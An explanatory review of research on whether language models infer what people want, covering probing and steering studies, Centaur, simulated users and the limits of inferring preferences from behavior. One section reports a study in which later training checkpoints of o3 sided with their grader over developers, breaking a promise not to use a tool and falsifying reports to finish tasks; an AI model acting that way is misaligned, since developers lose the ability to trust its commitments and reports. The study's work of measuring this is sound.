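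The models didn't always act on the wish. The chat version of Qwen2.5 3B respected a wish for recognition only 65% of the time and otherwise offered unrequested feedback. When Kwon steered the model by adding a fixed vector to its internal activity as it wrote, the figure rose to 98%. But the same steering reduced feedback from 77% of replies to 7% when people had asked for criticism. For another pair of goals, wanting support and wanting practical help, random vectors changed the replies about as much as the learned one. The steering tests used only chat models, so they don't show that the representation affects the output before instruction training.

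In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) compressed what three chat models inferred about their users into 128 numbers, covering 13 attributes from education to trust in AI. Rewriting those numbers changed 78% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers about the targeted attribute, compared with 13% for a random change. Changing the user's apparent intent also changed whether a model refused the same harmful request.

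A model's picture of its user can therefore affect what it does. But the method was not very precise, since 37% of the answers about other attributes changed too. Holmov and colleagues also tried to recover each model's own answers to multiple-choice questions, so their results show what the models assumed about users. A wrong assumption can influence a model's behavior as strongly as a correct one.

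Reading a representation and changing it are also separate tests. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) studied three chat models and found that the direction that best detected truthfulness or sentiment differed from the one that best changed it in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. A successful probe and a successful intervention on the same model may not involve quite the same representation.

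### Intent, style or topic

These results don't prove that the models represent intentions. The weighted sum works for any hidden cause of a text, including its style, its topic or the website it came from. If sellers always write in an advertising style, a model that tracks that style will predict their words as well as one that tracks their wish to sell, so training will reward both equally.

This objection applies to some well-known results. In 2024, Chen and colleagues reported that probes could read a user's age, gender, education and social class from a Llama 2 chat model with 94% to 98% accuracy. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained classifiers on the words and letter sequences of the same conversations, without using a language model, and they scored 92% to 98%. GPT-3.5 and a Llama 2 chat model had written those conversations to display each attribute, so the wording itself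 revealed it. When Garg trained the classifiers on conversations by one model and tested them on conversations by another, accuracy fell to between 76% and 90%, so some of the clues came from how a particular model writes. As Garg points out, the probes could not establish that Llama represents its user, though it may still do so.

Guessing a writer's traits from real conversations is harder. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) asked Kimi K2.6, a large model, to guess seven attributes of the users in about 7,500 conversations. It did better than always guessing the most common group on only two, gender and English proficiency. In smaller models, the topic of a conversation predicted the model's advice better than the user's demographics did. So a model that seems to treat older users differently may mostly be responding to what they talk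 about.

Some models do better than that on real text. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) tested Llama 3.3 70B on chat histories from which the researchers had removed everything users said explicitly about themselves. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.86 for the user's country and 0.76 for gender, while a classifier using hand-picked features scored 0.52 and 0.64. For age, the scores were close, at 0.51 for the model and 0.48 for the classifier. The model succeeded partly because of clues left in the text and partly because of stereotypes. A person's country is also much more stable than what they want from a particular message.

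Kwon's experiment addresses the objection more directly, because a classifier based on word counts failed where the probe succeeded. Kwon also checked whether the probe was only detecting emotional warmth, since a birthday present is a warmer subject than a portfolio. A probe trained only on warm messages identified the sender's wish in neutral ones 83% of the time in Qwen2.5 3B and 63% in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 50% for guessing. Warmth therefore can't be the whole explanation, but the representation in Llama depended heavily on the kind of message. A harder test would use sellers who imitate impartial reviewers, so that the style suggests one goal and the facts of the case suggest another.

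### Do better predictors represent intentions better?

None of these works measures whether models with lower perplexity on human text better represent what the writers want. Most of them use models of about the same size. Kwon's models range from 3 billion to 32 billion parameters, but the probe for stated wishes scored at or near 100% on all of them, leaving little room for improvement with size. Larger models were not consistently better at acting on the wish either. Without steering, Mistral 7B's responses followed a wish for recognition 88% of the time, compared with 82% for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5.

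*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a comparison by predictive ability, by following one model, OLMo 3 7B, through training. The researchers prompted copies of the model saved during training to continue descriptions of characters, such as one who "operates with intent to cause harm". They calculated a vector for malice from the difference between harmful and harmless continuations, and did the same for flattery, rudeness and humor. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of training, and vectors from early copies could still steer the finished chat model.

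The traits developed at different times. The effect of the malice vector stopped growing after about 12 billion tokens, while humor had barely emerged after trillions. If the strength of these vectors depended only on how well the model predicted text overall, the traits should have strengthened together. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that malice came first because it is simple and common online, which fits the idea that learning frequent, pervasive goals improves prediction most. However, the prompt describes the characters who have these traits, so the model did not have to infer the traits from anyone's writing.

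There is at least some evidence that larger models respond more to what a character in a story knows. A similar test for writers would need texts whose authors recorded their goals while writing, and models that differ in perplexity but are otherwise as similar as possible. The saved copies of OLMo and Pythia already meet the second requirement.

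## Predicting what people do next compared with naming what they intend

Few datasets record both what people did and what they were trying to do at the time. In *Humans' ALMANAC*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) built one from the Map Task, a classic experiment on cooperation. One player, the guide, has a map with a route. The other, the follower, has a similar map without the route and tries to draw the route from the guide's typed instructions. Fifty people played in 25 pairs, and in 13 of the pairs the guide could watch the follower draw.

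Players paused three times during the game to say what they were thinking. Right afterwards, they reviewed their own actions and chose three labels for each. One described what the pair was doing, such as "working toward a shared understanding". Another described what the player thought the partner had understood. The last gave the player's reason for the action, such as carrying out an agreed plan, checking with the partner or repairing a mistake. This produced 2,987 labeled actions.

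Six language models then tried to predict each player's next action and, separately, the labels the player had chosen. Four were general models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. The other two were smaller Qwen3 models that the researchers trained further on 19 of the sessions, keeping six for testing. These are the scores for followers whose guides could not see them draw:

| Model | Type of next action | What the pair was doing | What the partner understood | Reason for own action |
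|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 68% | 70% | 59% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 54% | 68% | 71% | 55% |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 54% | 64% | 67% | 52% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 51% | 64% | 72% | 53% |
| Qwen3 4B, trained further | 54% | 88% | 84% | 70% |
| Qwen3 30B, trained further | 52% | 55% | 77% | 54% |

Scores for predicting actions and for predicting labels are only loosely correlated. GPT-5.5 was the best at predicting actions, but the smallest model was far better at predicting the labels. When guides could see the drawing, the two models tied on actions at 56%, and the smallest model was again ahead on every label.

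Chen and colleagues conclude that success at one task need not imply success at the other. They base this partly on the models' results for the guide. The models always predicted the guide's type of action correctly but did badly on the guide's labels, getting the reason for an action right only 23% to 33% of the time. That contrast is weak evidence, because sending a message is the only type of action a guide can take. When the models had to predict what a guide would write, they did about as poorly as they did for followers.

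The label scores are also less impressive when compared with always guessing the most common label. In the test sessions, the most common label accounted on average for 57% of the answers about what the pair was doing, 65% of those about the partner and 42% of those about the player's own reasons. Every model scored below roughly these levels for guides, but the averages combine both roles, so the figures for guides alone could be lower. The models also received the player's earlier labels, and repeating the last one may often have given the right answer.

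Giving models the real labels for a player's state of mind improved their predictions of actions only slightly. It raised GPT-5.5's accuracy on followers' actions by 2 percentage points, and Claude's accuracy, with the drawing visible, from 47% to 51%. But Claude reached 60% using labels it had guessed itself, and 56% when it only wrote out some reasoning first. The extra step of reasoning may therefore matter more than accurate knowledge of the player's state.

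ALMANAC is also a limited test of intent because both players had the same goal, which was stated in the rules. The labels mostly describe how well the players were cooperating.

### Centaur

The largest test of predicting human actions comes from Centaur, a language model trained to predict the choices people make in psychology experiments. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They wrote out 160 experiments as plain text, including the instructions and what each participant saw and chose. In one, people repeatedly choose between two slot machines and see how many points they win. The collection, Psych-101, contains about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people.

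The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 70B further on this text. They left the original parameters unchanged and added new ones equal to 0.15% of the total. The training score counted only how well the model predicted the participants' choices, not how well it predicted the instructions.

The researchers tested Centaur on the tenth of participants they had held out of its training data, and on experiments increasingly different from those it was trained on. The scores are average surprisals in nats, so lower is better. Psychologists had designed the specialist models for particular kinds of experiment.

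| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialist model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| A familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A choice among three options, where similar tasks had two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, absent from the training data | 1.65 | 1.92 | None available |

Centaur's surprisal of 0.44 nats corresponds to a probability of about 64% for the choice a person made, and the specialist models' 0.56 nats corresponds to about 57%. Centaur beat the specialists in all but one of the experiments where the researchers could compare them. But the comparison somewhat favors Centaur, because the specialists had to predict people whose choices they had not been fitted to. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that psychologists usually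 fit such models to one person's choices and then predict that same person's later choices.

Centaur also rarely has to infer people's goals, because its input often states them in the first paragraph. For the slot machines, the input includes the fact that participants are instructed to win as many points as possible. A predictor of ordinary text would have to consider several possible goals. A good score therefore shows that a model can predict how people pursue a goal it has been given.

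### Does predicting choices make it a model of the mind?

Binz and colleagues present Centaur as a step toward a unified theory of cognition. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues reply in *Centaur: A model without a theory* that "successful prediction does not imply successful explanation", and that Centaur lacks the most basic limits of human thinking. Cathleen O'Grady's 2025 news story for *Science*, *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, describes two of the critics' tests. Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people commonly manage about seven, and it gave reaction times of one millisecond when prompted to.

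These tests are good evidence that Centaur does not remember or react as people do. They are weaker evidence about whether it has learned how people choose between options, which most of its training data covers. The two sides are closer on explanation than the titles of their papers suggest. Marcel Binz told The New York Times (2025) that Centaur does not yet point to a new theory of the mind, at least not by itself, and that he hoped it would serve as a benchmark for such theories.

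Centaur may predict choices without using the task at all, which would be more damaging. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition*, tested this on the four tasks where Centaur had done best. They deleted the instructions, replaced them with an order to answer "J" every time, or removed everything except the list of past choices. Centaur still predicted people better than the specialist models on all four tasks when the instructions were deleted or replaced, and on two when it had only the past choices.

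Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial patterns, such as people's tendency to repeat or alternate their answers. But Centaur's predictions got significantly worse in every condition, so it was using some of the missing information. The order to answer "J" is also an odd test of a predictor, because the record showed that the participant had not been following it. A system trained to predict the participant should base its predictions on that record.

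Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, separated the possible sources of information more finely. They trained fourteen smaller models, with 135 million to 14 billion parameters, on Psych-101. In 27 experiments, they kept the sentences around each choice but replaced what the participant saw and the feedback they received with generic placeholders. By the researchers' measure, this removed 75.7% of what the models had learned, and predictions fell below chance. Past choices alone therefore can't explain how well these models predict.

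That is a strong reply to the simplest version of the shortcut argument, although it comes from models similar to Centaur, not Centaur itself. The strangeness of the altered text may also explain some of the drop, since a model that had only lost useful information should fall no lower than chance.

Oh and Gobet also found limits to what the training can achieve. On familiar experiments, a model with 0.6 billion parameters could match their copy of the 70-billion-parameter Centaur. On 18 experiments from outside the training data, larger models did clearly better, but only three of the fourteen models predicted people better than an ordinary 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 not trained on Psych-101. Oh and Gobet propose using such models to estimate how predictable people's choices are, and therefore how much room a theory of cognition has to improve. They do not regard the models themselves as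 theories.

### Predicting a choice and making one

A model that predicts each of a person's choices well may still behave differently from that person when it generates choices of its own. Suppose someone picks one slot machine 50 times and then the other 50 times. The rule "same as last time" correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first, but a model that used this rule to generate its own choices would never switch machines.

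Namazova and colleagues tested Centaur on a similar game. For 50 turns, one machine pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and then the odds swap. The recorded choices came from a simple learning model, so this part of the study does not compare Centaur with people directly. Centaur predicted those choices better than the original Llama did. But when the researchers fed Centaur its own choices, it adapted only weakly after the swap, and in some runs it kept picking the machine that now paid less often. Llama behaved more like the learning model, even though it had predicted the choices less well.

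The other two tests did use human data. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, people have to discover a hidden sorting rule and notice when it changes. Centaur, which had not been trained on this test, made many more errors than people, both by sticking to old rules and by abandoning correct ones. In a game that varies how many choices remain, people explore more when they have longer to benefit from what they learn. Centaur did not show this effect.

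Binz and colleagues had used the same game as evidence that Centaur behaves like a person when it plays alone. They found that it won about as much as people did (an average of 54.1, compared with 52.8) and explored uncertain options to a similar degree. Both results could be right, because the studies measured different things. A model can match people's average winnings without matching how they change their behavior with the number of turns left.

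*Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) argues that Centaur's task in every experiment is to continue a story about someone taking part in an experiment. The participant is trying to win points, sort cards or remember letters, while Centaur predicts the text. Centaur could therefore predict people very well without having any of their goals.

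### Simulated users

Developers face the same distinction when they build simulated users, which are language models that stand in for people to test a chat assistant or predict how readers will react to an article. The obvious way to build one is to train a model to predict real users' messages. *HumanLM* (Wu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compared this with training a model to match the attitudes behind the messages.

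Their method gives the language model Qwen3 8B a description of a user and something that user replied to, such as a news report. Qwen3 then describes one aspect of the user's likely state of mind, such as a goal, belief, emotion or stance. Another language model scores how well this description fits the user's real reply, and reinforcement learning trains Qwen3 to score higher. Qwen3 is also scored on whole replies, which it writes after reasoning about the user's state.

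The full dataset contains about 216,000 replies from 26,000 people, including book reviews, political comments and work emails, and the researchers kept part of it for testing. A different language model from the one used in training judged how well the simulated replies captured the points in the real ones. These are the average scores out of 100:

| Version of Qwen3 8B | Score |
|---|---|
| Trained to imitate users' replies | 6.5 |
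| No extra training | 9.5 |
| Rewarded for matching the points in replies | 10.3 |
| Rewarded for matching states of mind as well | 13.2 |

Wu and colleagues report that training the model on users' own words made it worse at capturing what they had to say. It picked up their tone but often took the opposite side. All the scores were low, however, and even the best method missed most of what people said.

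The test may also put imitation at a disadvantage. Suppose 60% of people like a user would oppose a policy and 40% would support it. A perfect predictor writes an opposing reply 60% of the time, so it matches the user's stance in 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of cases. A model that always opposes the policy matches 60%. Rewarding a model for matches pushes it toward the most common stance, while imitation teaches it to express each stance as often as people do. The imitating model might therefore have learned more about users than its replies suggest.

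Wu and colleagues also asked 111 people to answer a Reddit post and then compare three simulated replies with their own. The model trained on states of mind produced the closest reply for 41.4% of people, compared with 30.6% and 27.9% for the two alternatives. This is better evidence than a language model's judgment, because each person was judging what they themselves had meant. But neither alternative had been trained to imitate users, so the study doesn't show whether training a model to imitate users works worse.

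Imitation seems to capture how people try to get what they want from an assistant. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) tests UserLM-8b, a model trained on the user's side of real conversations. Simulated users received a written description of what to ask for, and three of them conveyed between 76% and 86% of the information in it. Simulators based on GPT models tended to follow the description closely and state each detail once. UserLM-8b varied its wording and the length of its conversations more, and assistants did about 17% worse at their tasks when they talked to it. An assistant that does well with a predictable simulated user may therefore struggle with a real one.

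In that test, the simulator was given the goal. On Wu and colleagues' chat data, UserLM-8b had to continue real conversations without being given a goal, and it scored 2.5, compared with 6.1 for the model trained on states of mind. Even simulators that are given a goal may not follow it consistently. *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI* (2025) examines 52 conversations in which two small chat models played customers with set goals, and finds that the models had trouble sticking to those goals over several turns. It proposes keeping a running record of how much of the goal the simulated user has achieved.

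Most of these goals are inferred from text. Wu and colleagues' judge worked from the users' replies, and nobody asked the users what they had wanted. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) likewise has a language model read a finished conversation and list the user's goals. One of its sample users asks whether an allergy medicine causes weight gain, and then how much weight someone would lose in 40 days without sugar. That person might want to lose weight or be deciding whether to keep taking the medicine. A simulator that matches the extracted goal could reproduce the conversation well whichever motive the person had.

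### Knowing what someone wants and doing it

A model can also identify what someone wants and then do something else. Some of the chat models in Kwon's experiment represented a sender's wish for recognition and still offered unrequested criticism. Next-word training does not teach a model to serve the people whose text it predicts. Developers try to teach this later, partly through reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's outputs and high-scoring behavior becomes more likely.

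This later training has side effects. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) uses a successor to Psych-101 with 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people. According to Oh and Gobet's summary, it found that models of all sizes and families match human behavior less well after post-training. That isn't necessarily a fault, since a good assistant shouldn't copy people's mistakes. The problem is more serious if a model learns to please a grader whose goals differ from those of the people the model works for.

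Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether OpenAI's o3 follows its grader's preferences over its developers'. They took four saved versions from one run of reinforcement learning, without safety training, and trained copies of each on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. One copy's documents said that the grader preferred single quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership preferred double ones, while another copy's documents said the reverse. If each copy uses the style its documents say the grader prefers, the model is following the grader's preferences over its developers'.

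A model that learns only what the grader likes might adopt that style because it infers that users like it too. Comparing two copies rules out that explanation, because the opposing documents describe users or developers as wanting something else.

Across 14 coding tests, the later versions sided more with the grader, whether the grader conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. This increase was clear on some tests and uncertain on others. The balance changed comparatively little in conflicts that did not involve the grader, so it is unlikely that the later versions had simply become more responsive to any preference they read about.

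The researchers then replaced the question of style with one of honesty. In this test, a model has to promise a supervisor not to use a particular editing tool, and then faces a choice between keeping its word and finishing the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing and leadership wants honesty | Told the reverse | Difference |
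|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Percentages have little room to move near 0 or 100, so Højmark and colleagues measure the differences in coding style in log odds. With natural logarithms, the difference here grows from about 0.7 to 4.2. A second test, which tempts the model to falsify a report, shows the same pattern.

In one example the researchers selected, the late version recalled that leadership considered any broken commitment a failure, so it had the right information about what its developers wanted. It then reasoned that its work would be graded by whether the code passed its tests, and it acted on that belief by making the promise and breaking it.

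Another example is less clear because the model recalled the grader's preference but not the leadership's, so some of the effect could come from what the model remembered rather than whose preference it favored. The evidence of a rise during training also comes from a single run, and mostly from short programming tasks. Højmark and colleagues checked their method on models they had trained to please the grader, users or leadership. The method usually identified whom a model had been trained to please, but on three of four tests it found that the model trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader. Faults in the invented documents could bias any one measurement like this, but they can't easily explain the change between early and late versions of a model that had trained on the same documents.

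Better knowledge of what people want would not by itself prevent this behavior. When the grader rewards what the developers intended, a model that serves the developers can act identically to one that serves the grader, and training cannot favor the one that serves the developers.

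## Why behavior alone does not reveal what a person wants

Two people with different goals can also act identically, and someone who sees only their actions can't tell which goal each person has. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied this problem in inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods for inferring goals from actions. Most of these methods assume that a person always chooses the best action, apart from random slips. Armstrong and Mindermann asked what an observer could learn without that assumption.

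They divide a person into two parts. A reward function scores every action in every situation from −1 to 1, according to how much the person wants it. A planner turns those scores into behavior, and it includes all the person's skill, forgetfulness and bias:

behavior = planner(reward function)

The observer in their proof already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so watching for longer would add nothing. A perfect predictor of someone's writing would likewise give us the whole left side of the equation and still leave two unknowns on the right.

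### Apples, chocolate and chips

Suppose Mara picks an apple over chocolate, an apple over chips, and chocolate over chips. At least three explanations fit:

| Explanation | Apple | Chocolate | Chips | How Mara chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 1 | 0 | −1 | Takes the snack she wants more |
| Perfectly mistaken | −1 | 0 | 1 | Takes the snack she wants less |
| No goal | 0 | 0 | 0 | Takes an apple if there is one, otherwise chocolate |

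All three predict the same choice from every pair, but each has a different implication for what a friend should buy Mara. The friend should buy apples if she is competent and chips if she is perfectly mistaken. If she has no goal, it doesn't matter which the friend buys.

Any behavior is compatible with any goal. Armstrong and Mindermann prove this with a planner that ignores the reward function and so produces the observed behavior whatever the goal is. Using an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, they add that whatever a helper does, there is some possible goal for which it falls short of the best result by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

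The "competent" explanation can also be absurd. In its general form, it assumes a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, which implies that someone who misses a train wanted to miss it.

In the earlier blender example, a reader could infer the writer's goal from the words only because the example specified in advance how a seller and a reporter would write. Without that assumption, a reporter who was bad at reporting could also have written "simply the best".

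### Why simplicity does not settle it

A perfectly mistaken Mara seems far-fetched, and people normally prefer the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a description's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can produce it.

A program that describes a planner and a goal can produce the behavior with one more short instruction, "apply the planner to the goal", so no such pair can be much simpler than the behavior itself. The no-goal explanation is about as simple as the behavior, because it consists of the behavior plus a row of zeros. Reversing both the goal and the planner adds little more than two minus signs, so a goal and its opposite are always about equally simple.

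They argue that a reasonable explanation is longer because it must also specify which actions are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for various goods. This is an example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects a judgment. A record of the prices people offered doesn't label any of them as a mistake. A full account would have to do that and include why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

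This last step is the weakest, and Armstrong and Mindermann call it a conjecture. An explanation can contain more information than a list of facts and still be the shortest way to produce the list. The laws of motion are far shorter than a table of every planet's past positions. People's real goals and errors might likewise be the most compact description of their behavior, in which case the simplest explanation would be the right one. The firmer result is that badly wrong explanations are almost as simple as the simplest one. Simplicity is therefore an unreliable way to choose among explanations, especially since no general method exists for finding the shortest program.

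### An analogy with reading times

The result resembles Cotterell's proof that for any pattern of reading difficulty, some language model fits it. Each proof has a component that nobody can observe directly, which is the reader's language model in Cotterell's proof and the planner in the other. Because that component is free to vary, each proof can make it fit any data by building it from the data it is supposed to explain.

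The analogy is limited because surprisal theory specifies how probability relates to difficulty, while the relation between goals and behavior is unknown. Once researchers choose a number of milliseconds per bit, a complete set of difficulties determines the reader's probabilities. Even a complete record of behavior, however, leaves every goal possible. The practical consequences also differ. A language model built to match reading times still gets those times right, but a friend who acts on a false account of Mara's goals brings her the wrong snack.

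### Knowing how people go wrong

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that to infer what people want, an observer needs some assumptions about their goals or errors that don't come from watching them. They think people must share many of these assumptions, because people often agree about what someone else wants.

Independent evidence about memory and error can support some of these assumptions. If experiments show that people forget items on long shopping lists, a missing item is weak evidence that the shopper didn't want it. Owain Evans and colleagues used this approach in 2015, inferring people's preferences together with specific biases such as short-sighted planning.

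A field experiment by Alexandre Mas and Amanda Pallais shows how much such an assumption can matter. Applicants to a call center chose between two jobs with the same work but different pay and working arrangements. Some chose the less flexible job even when it paid $5 less. Taken at face value, their choices mean they preferred less flexibility and lower pay. Mas and Pallais instead treated these choices as a sign of inattention and estimated that 25% to 30% of applicants were choosing at random. *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) reuses the data and removes the estimated inattention before calculating how much pay people would give up for flexibility. The correction is sensible, but it relies on the researchers' judgment that hardly anyone wants the worse job.

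Seeing someone in different situations can also help reveal what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. Bob is betting as if he has that pair, but Alice stays in the game. She may want the money and think Bob is unlikely to have the pair, or she may want to flatter him by losing and believe from his betting that he has it. If she later sees that Bob holds the winning cards, her next move will reveal more about her motive, because she should fold if she wants the money and stay in if she wants to lose.

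But this test assumes that Alice acts sensibly on what she knows. If she were perfectly mistaken, she would do the reverse. Observing more situations therefore helps only if the observer also assumes some limit on how wrong people can be. Examining Alice's brain activity might show whether she was thinking about the cards or about Bob, but only if the observer knew what each part of that activity meant.

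### What people say they want

*Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) argues that writing is behavior too, so it does not by itself reveal what a person wants, even when people write about their own goals and mistakes. Language models learn from many such descriptions in diaries, apologies, advice columns and psychology papers. But an algorithm could treat every statement as something a person says for effect, like a dishonest politician's speech, and learn nothing from it about what the person really wants.

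Armstrong describes an optimistic scenario in which programmers label a few examples of preferences, beliefs and biases, and the algorithm learns enough from them to use the rest of human writing as evidence. In the pessimistic scenario, wants and errors are too entangled to separate with a few labels. The algorithm can then predict that a psychologist would write a certain paper, but it can't use the paper to tell an error from a want. Anchoring is a difficult case because it is formally very similar to a taste.

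Language models seem closer to the optimistic scenario, at least for simple cases. Kwon's probes could infer a sender's wish from a casual remark, which would be hard if the models treated all such remarks as uninformative. A model that has learned how people use phrases like "by mistake" is also unlikely to infer that everyone wants the opposite of what they pursue. The more realistic danger is that it will take people's statements about themselves as true when those people are mistaken.

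People's accounts of themselves are unreliable in several ways. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of questions can change how people describe their own values, and that people overlook their own biases. In another study, some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. Saxena and colleagues cite research showing that the preferences people state in surveys don't always match what they do.

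Sammy Martin, replying to Armstrong's post, suggests looking for evidence of what people want by comparing what they do with what they approve of. Someone might check their phone all evening but approve of an app that locks it. If the same preferences produce both the action and the approval, the difference between them must come from bias. But this requires another assumption, that the preferences are the same, which may be false, since the person might approve of the app only because it sounds responsible.

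### Do language models expect people to be rational?

Language models also make assumptions about how people choose, whether or not anyone intended them to. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng et al., 2025) tested how well five models predict people's choices between gambles. It used 9,831 choices, each with answers from at least 15 people, and compared the models' predictions with people's real choices and with a rule that always picks the gamble with the higher expected value (average payout).

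| Who chose or predicted | Correlation with the expected-value rule | Correlation with people's choices |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.48 | – |
| GPT-4o, answering directly | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3 8B, reasoning first | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3 70B, reasoning first | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, reasoning first | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o, reasoning first | 0.94 | 0.61 |

When GPT-4o wrote out its reasoning, its predictions of people's choices followed the expected-value rule almost perfectly, although people followed it only loosely. When it was asked to predict monkeys' choices instead, its answers were less rational and closer to what people had chosen.

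Asking the models for a single answer can't be the main explanation for this gap, because the results were similar when the models estimated what proportion of people would choose each gamble. It could still explain part of the gap. If 70% of people chose the gamble with the higher expected value in every problem, a model that always predicted the majority choice would look perfectly rational.

Liu and colleagues also tested inference in the other direction, from choices to preferences. The models compared 47 choices among sets of candies by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular candy. For example, taking that candy instead of two others suggests a stronger liking than taking it when nothing else is on offer. GPT-4o's ranking correlated at 0.97 with people's ranking and at 0.95 with the ranking from a formula that assumes nearly rational choices. People's ranking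 correlated at 0.98 with the formula's.

The models therefore interpret people's choices much as people do, since people also tend to assume that others choose rationally. The models may plausibly have learned this from text, which contains people's explanations of each other's behavior as well as the behavior itself. Liu and colleagues suggest another possible cause, which is that editors remove many mistakes from the text models train on. They did not test either explanation.

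### Newer models

All five of those models date from 2024. The closest test of later models uses a game called the beauty contest. Players pick numbers from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to a set fraction of the average wins. If the fraction is two thirds and the average is 36, the target is 24. Perfect reasoners who expected everyone else to reason perfectly would all choose 0, but 0 usually loses against real people.

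HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* reports that the models overestimate how rationally their human opponents will play, whether those opponents are first-year students or experienced scientists. The models included Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, according to The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds*, so the tendency continued into 2025, at least in this game.

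The evidence on 2026 models is less direct because most of it concerns the models' own choices, and a model that chose rationally could still expect people to make mistakes. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that models that reason before answering maximize expected gains by default. But *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) found that context easily swayed twelve models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. On average, the models were more than twice as likely to choose the premium version of a product when the prompt presented the purchase as something like a treat or an upgrade rather than as routine. Newer models are also not simply more rational, since Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that more advanced models gave more human-like answers on tasks about preferences but often gave rational answers on tasks about beliefs.

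Studies in which models simulate people are more relevant. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) found that extra reasoning did not help GPT-5 simulate how people deal with online security, and suggests that larger models may give overly rational answers. Saxena and colleagues repeated the call center experiment with eight language models. As the pay gap changed, the models switched abruptly from one job to the other, while people shifted gradually. Real applicants differ in how much they value flexibility, so the models may have been too consistent and not necessarily too rational. None of these studies repeats the gamble test with a 2026 model, so it is uncertain how rationally the newest models predict people will act.

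### How a mistake becomes a preference

Suppose Lena has to choose between two health plans that differ only in cost. Plan A costs $1,000 a year, and she pays the first $1,000 of her medical bills. Plan B costs $1,700 a year, and she pays the first $500. Plan B can save her at most $500 in bills but costs $700 more, so it leaves her at least $200 worse off however high her bills are. Lena chooses Plan B anyway, because she compared only how much of her medical bills she would have to pay under each plan.

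An assistant that assumes Lena chose rationally has to explain why Plan B was worth the money. It might infer that she hates unexpected bills and will pay at least $200 a year to make them smaller. It could then choose expensive car and home insurance for her, based on a preference she never had.

How confident the assistant should be depends on how often people make this mistake. Suppose that 10% of customers really do hate unexpected bills that much and always choose Plan B, while the other 90% care only about the total cost. After one choice of Plan B, the probability that Lena belongs to the first group is:

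0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × chance of a mistake)

Here are the results under three assumptions about the customers who care only about cost:

| Assumption | After one choice of Plan B | After choosing it three years in a row |
|---|---|---|
| They never make this mistake | 100% | 100% |
| Each has a 20% chance of making it, separately each year | 36% | 93% |
| The same 20% make it every year | 36% | 36% |

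In the middle row, the assistant treats mistakes as random slips, as many methods for inferring goals do. This works for a single choice, but a person who habitually looks at the wrong number will probably do it every year. The assistant then counts one misunderstanding as three separate pieces of evidence, so more observation makes it more confident in the wrong answer.

Asking Lena why she chose Plan B, or showing her each plan's total cost with low, medium and high medical bills, would reveal more about what she wants than her choices alone. If she then switched to Plan A, her earlier choices were probably mistakes. If she kept Plan B, she might really hate unexpected bills. Both conclusions assume that seeing the totals could correct her arithmetic without changing what she wants.
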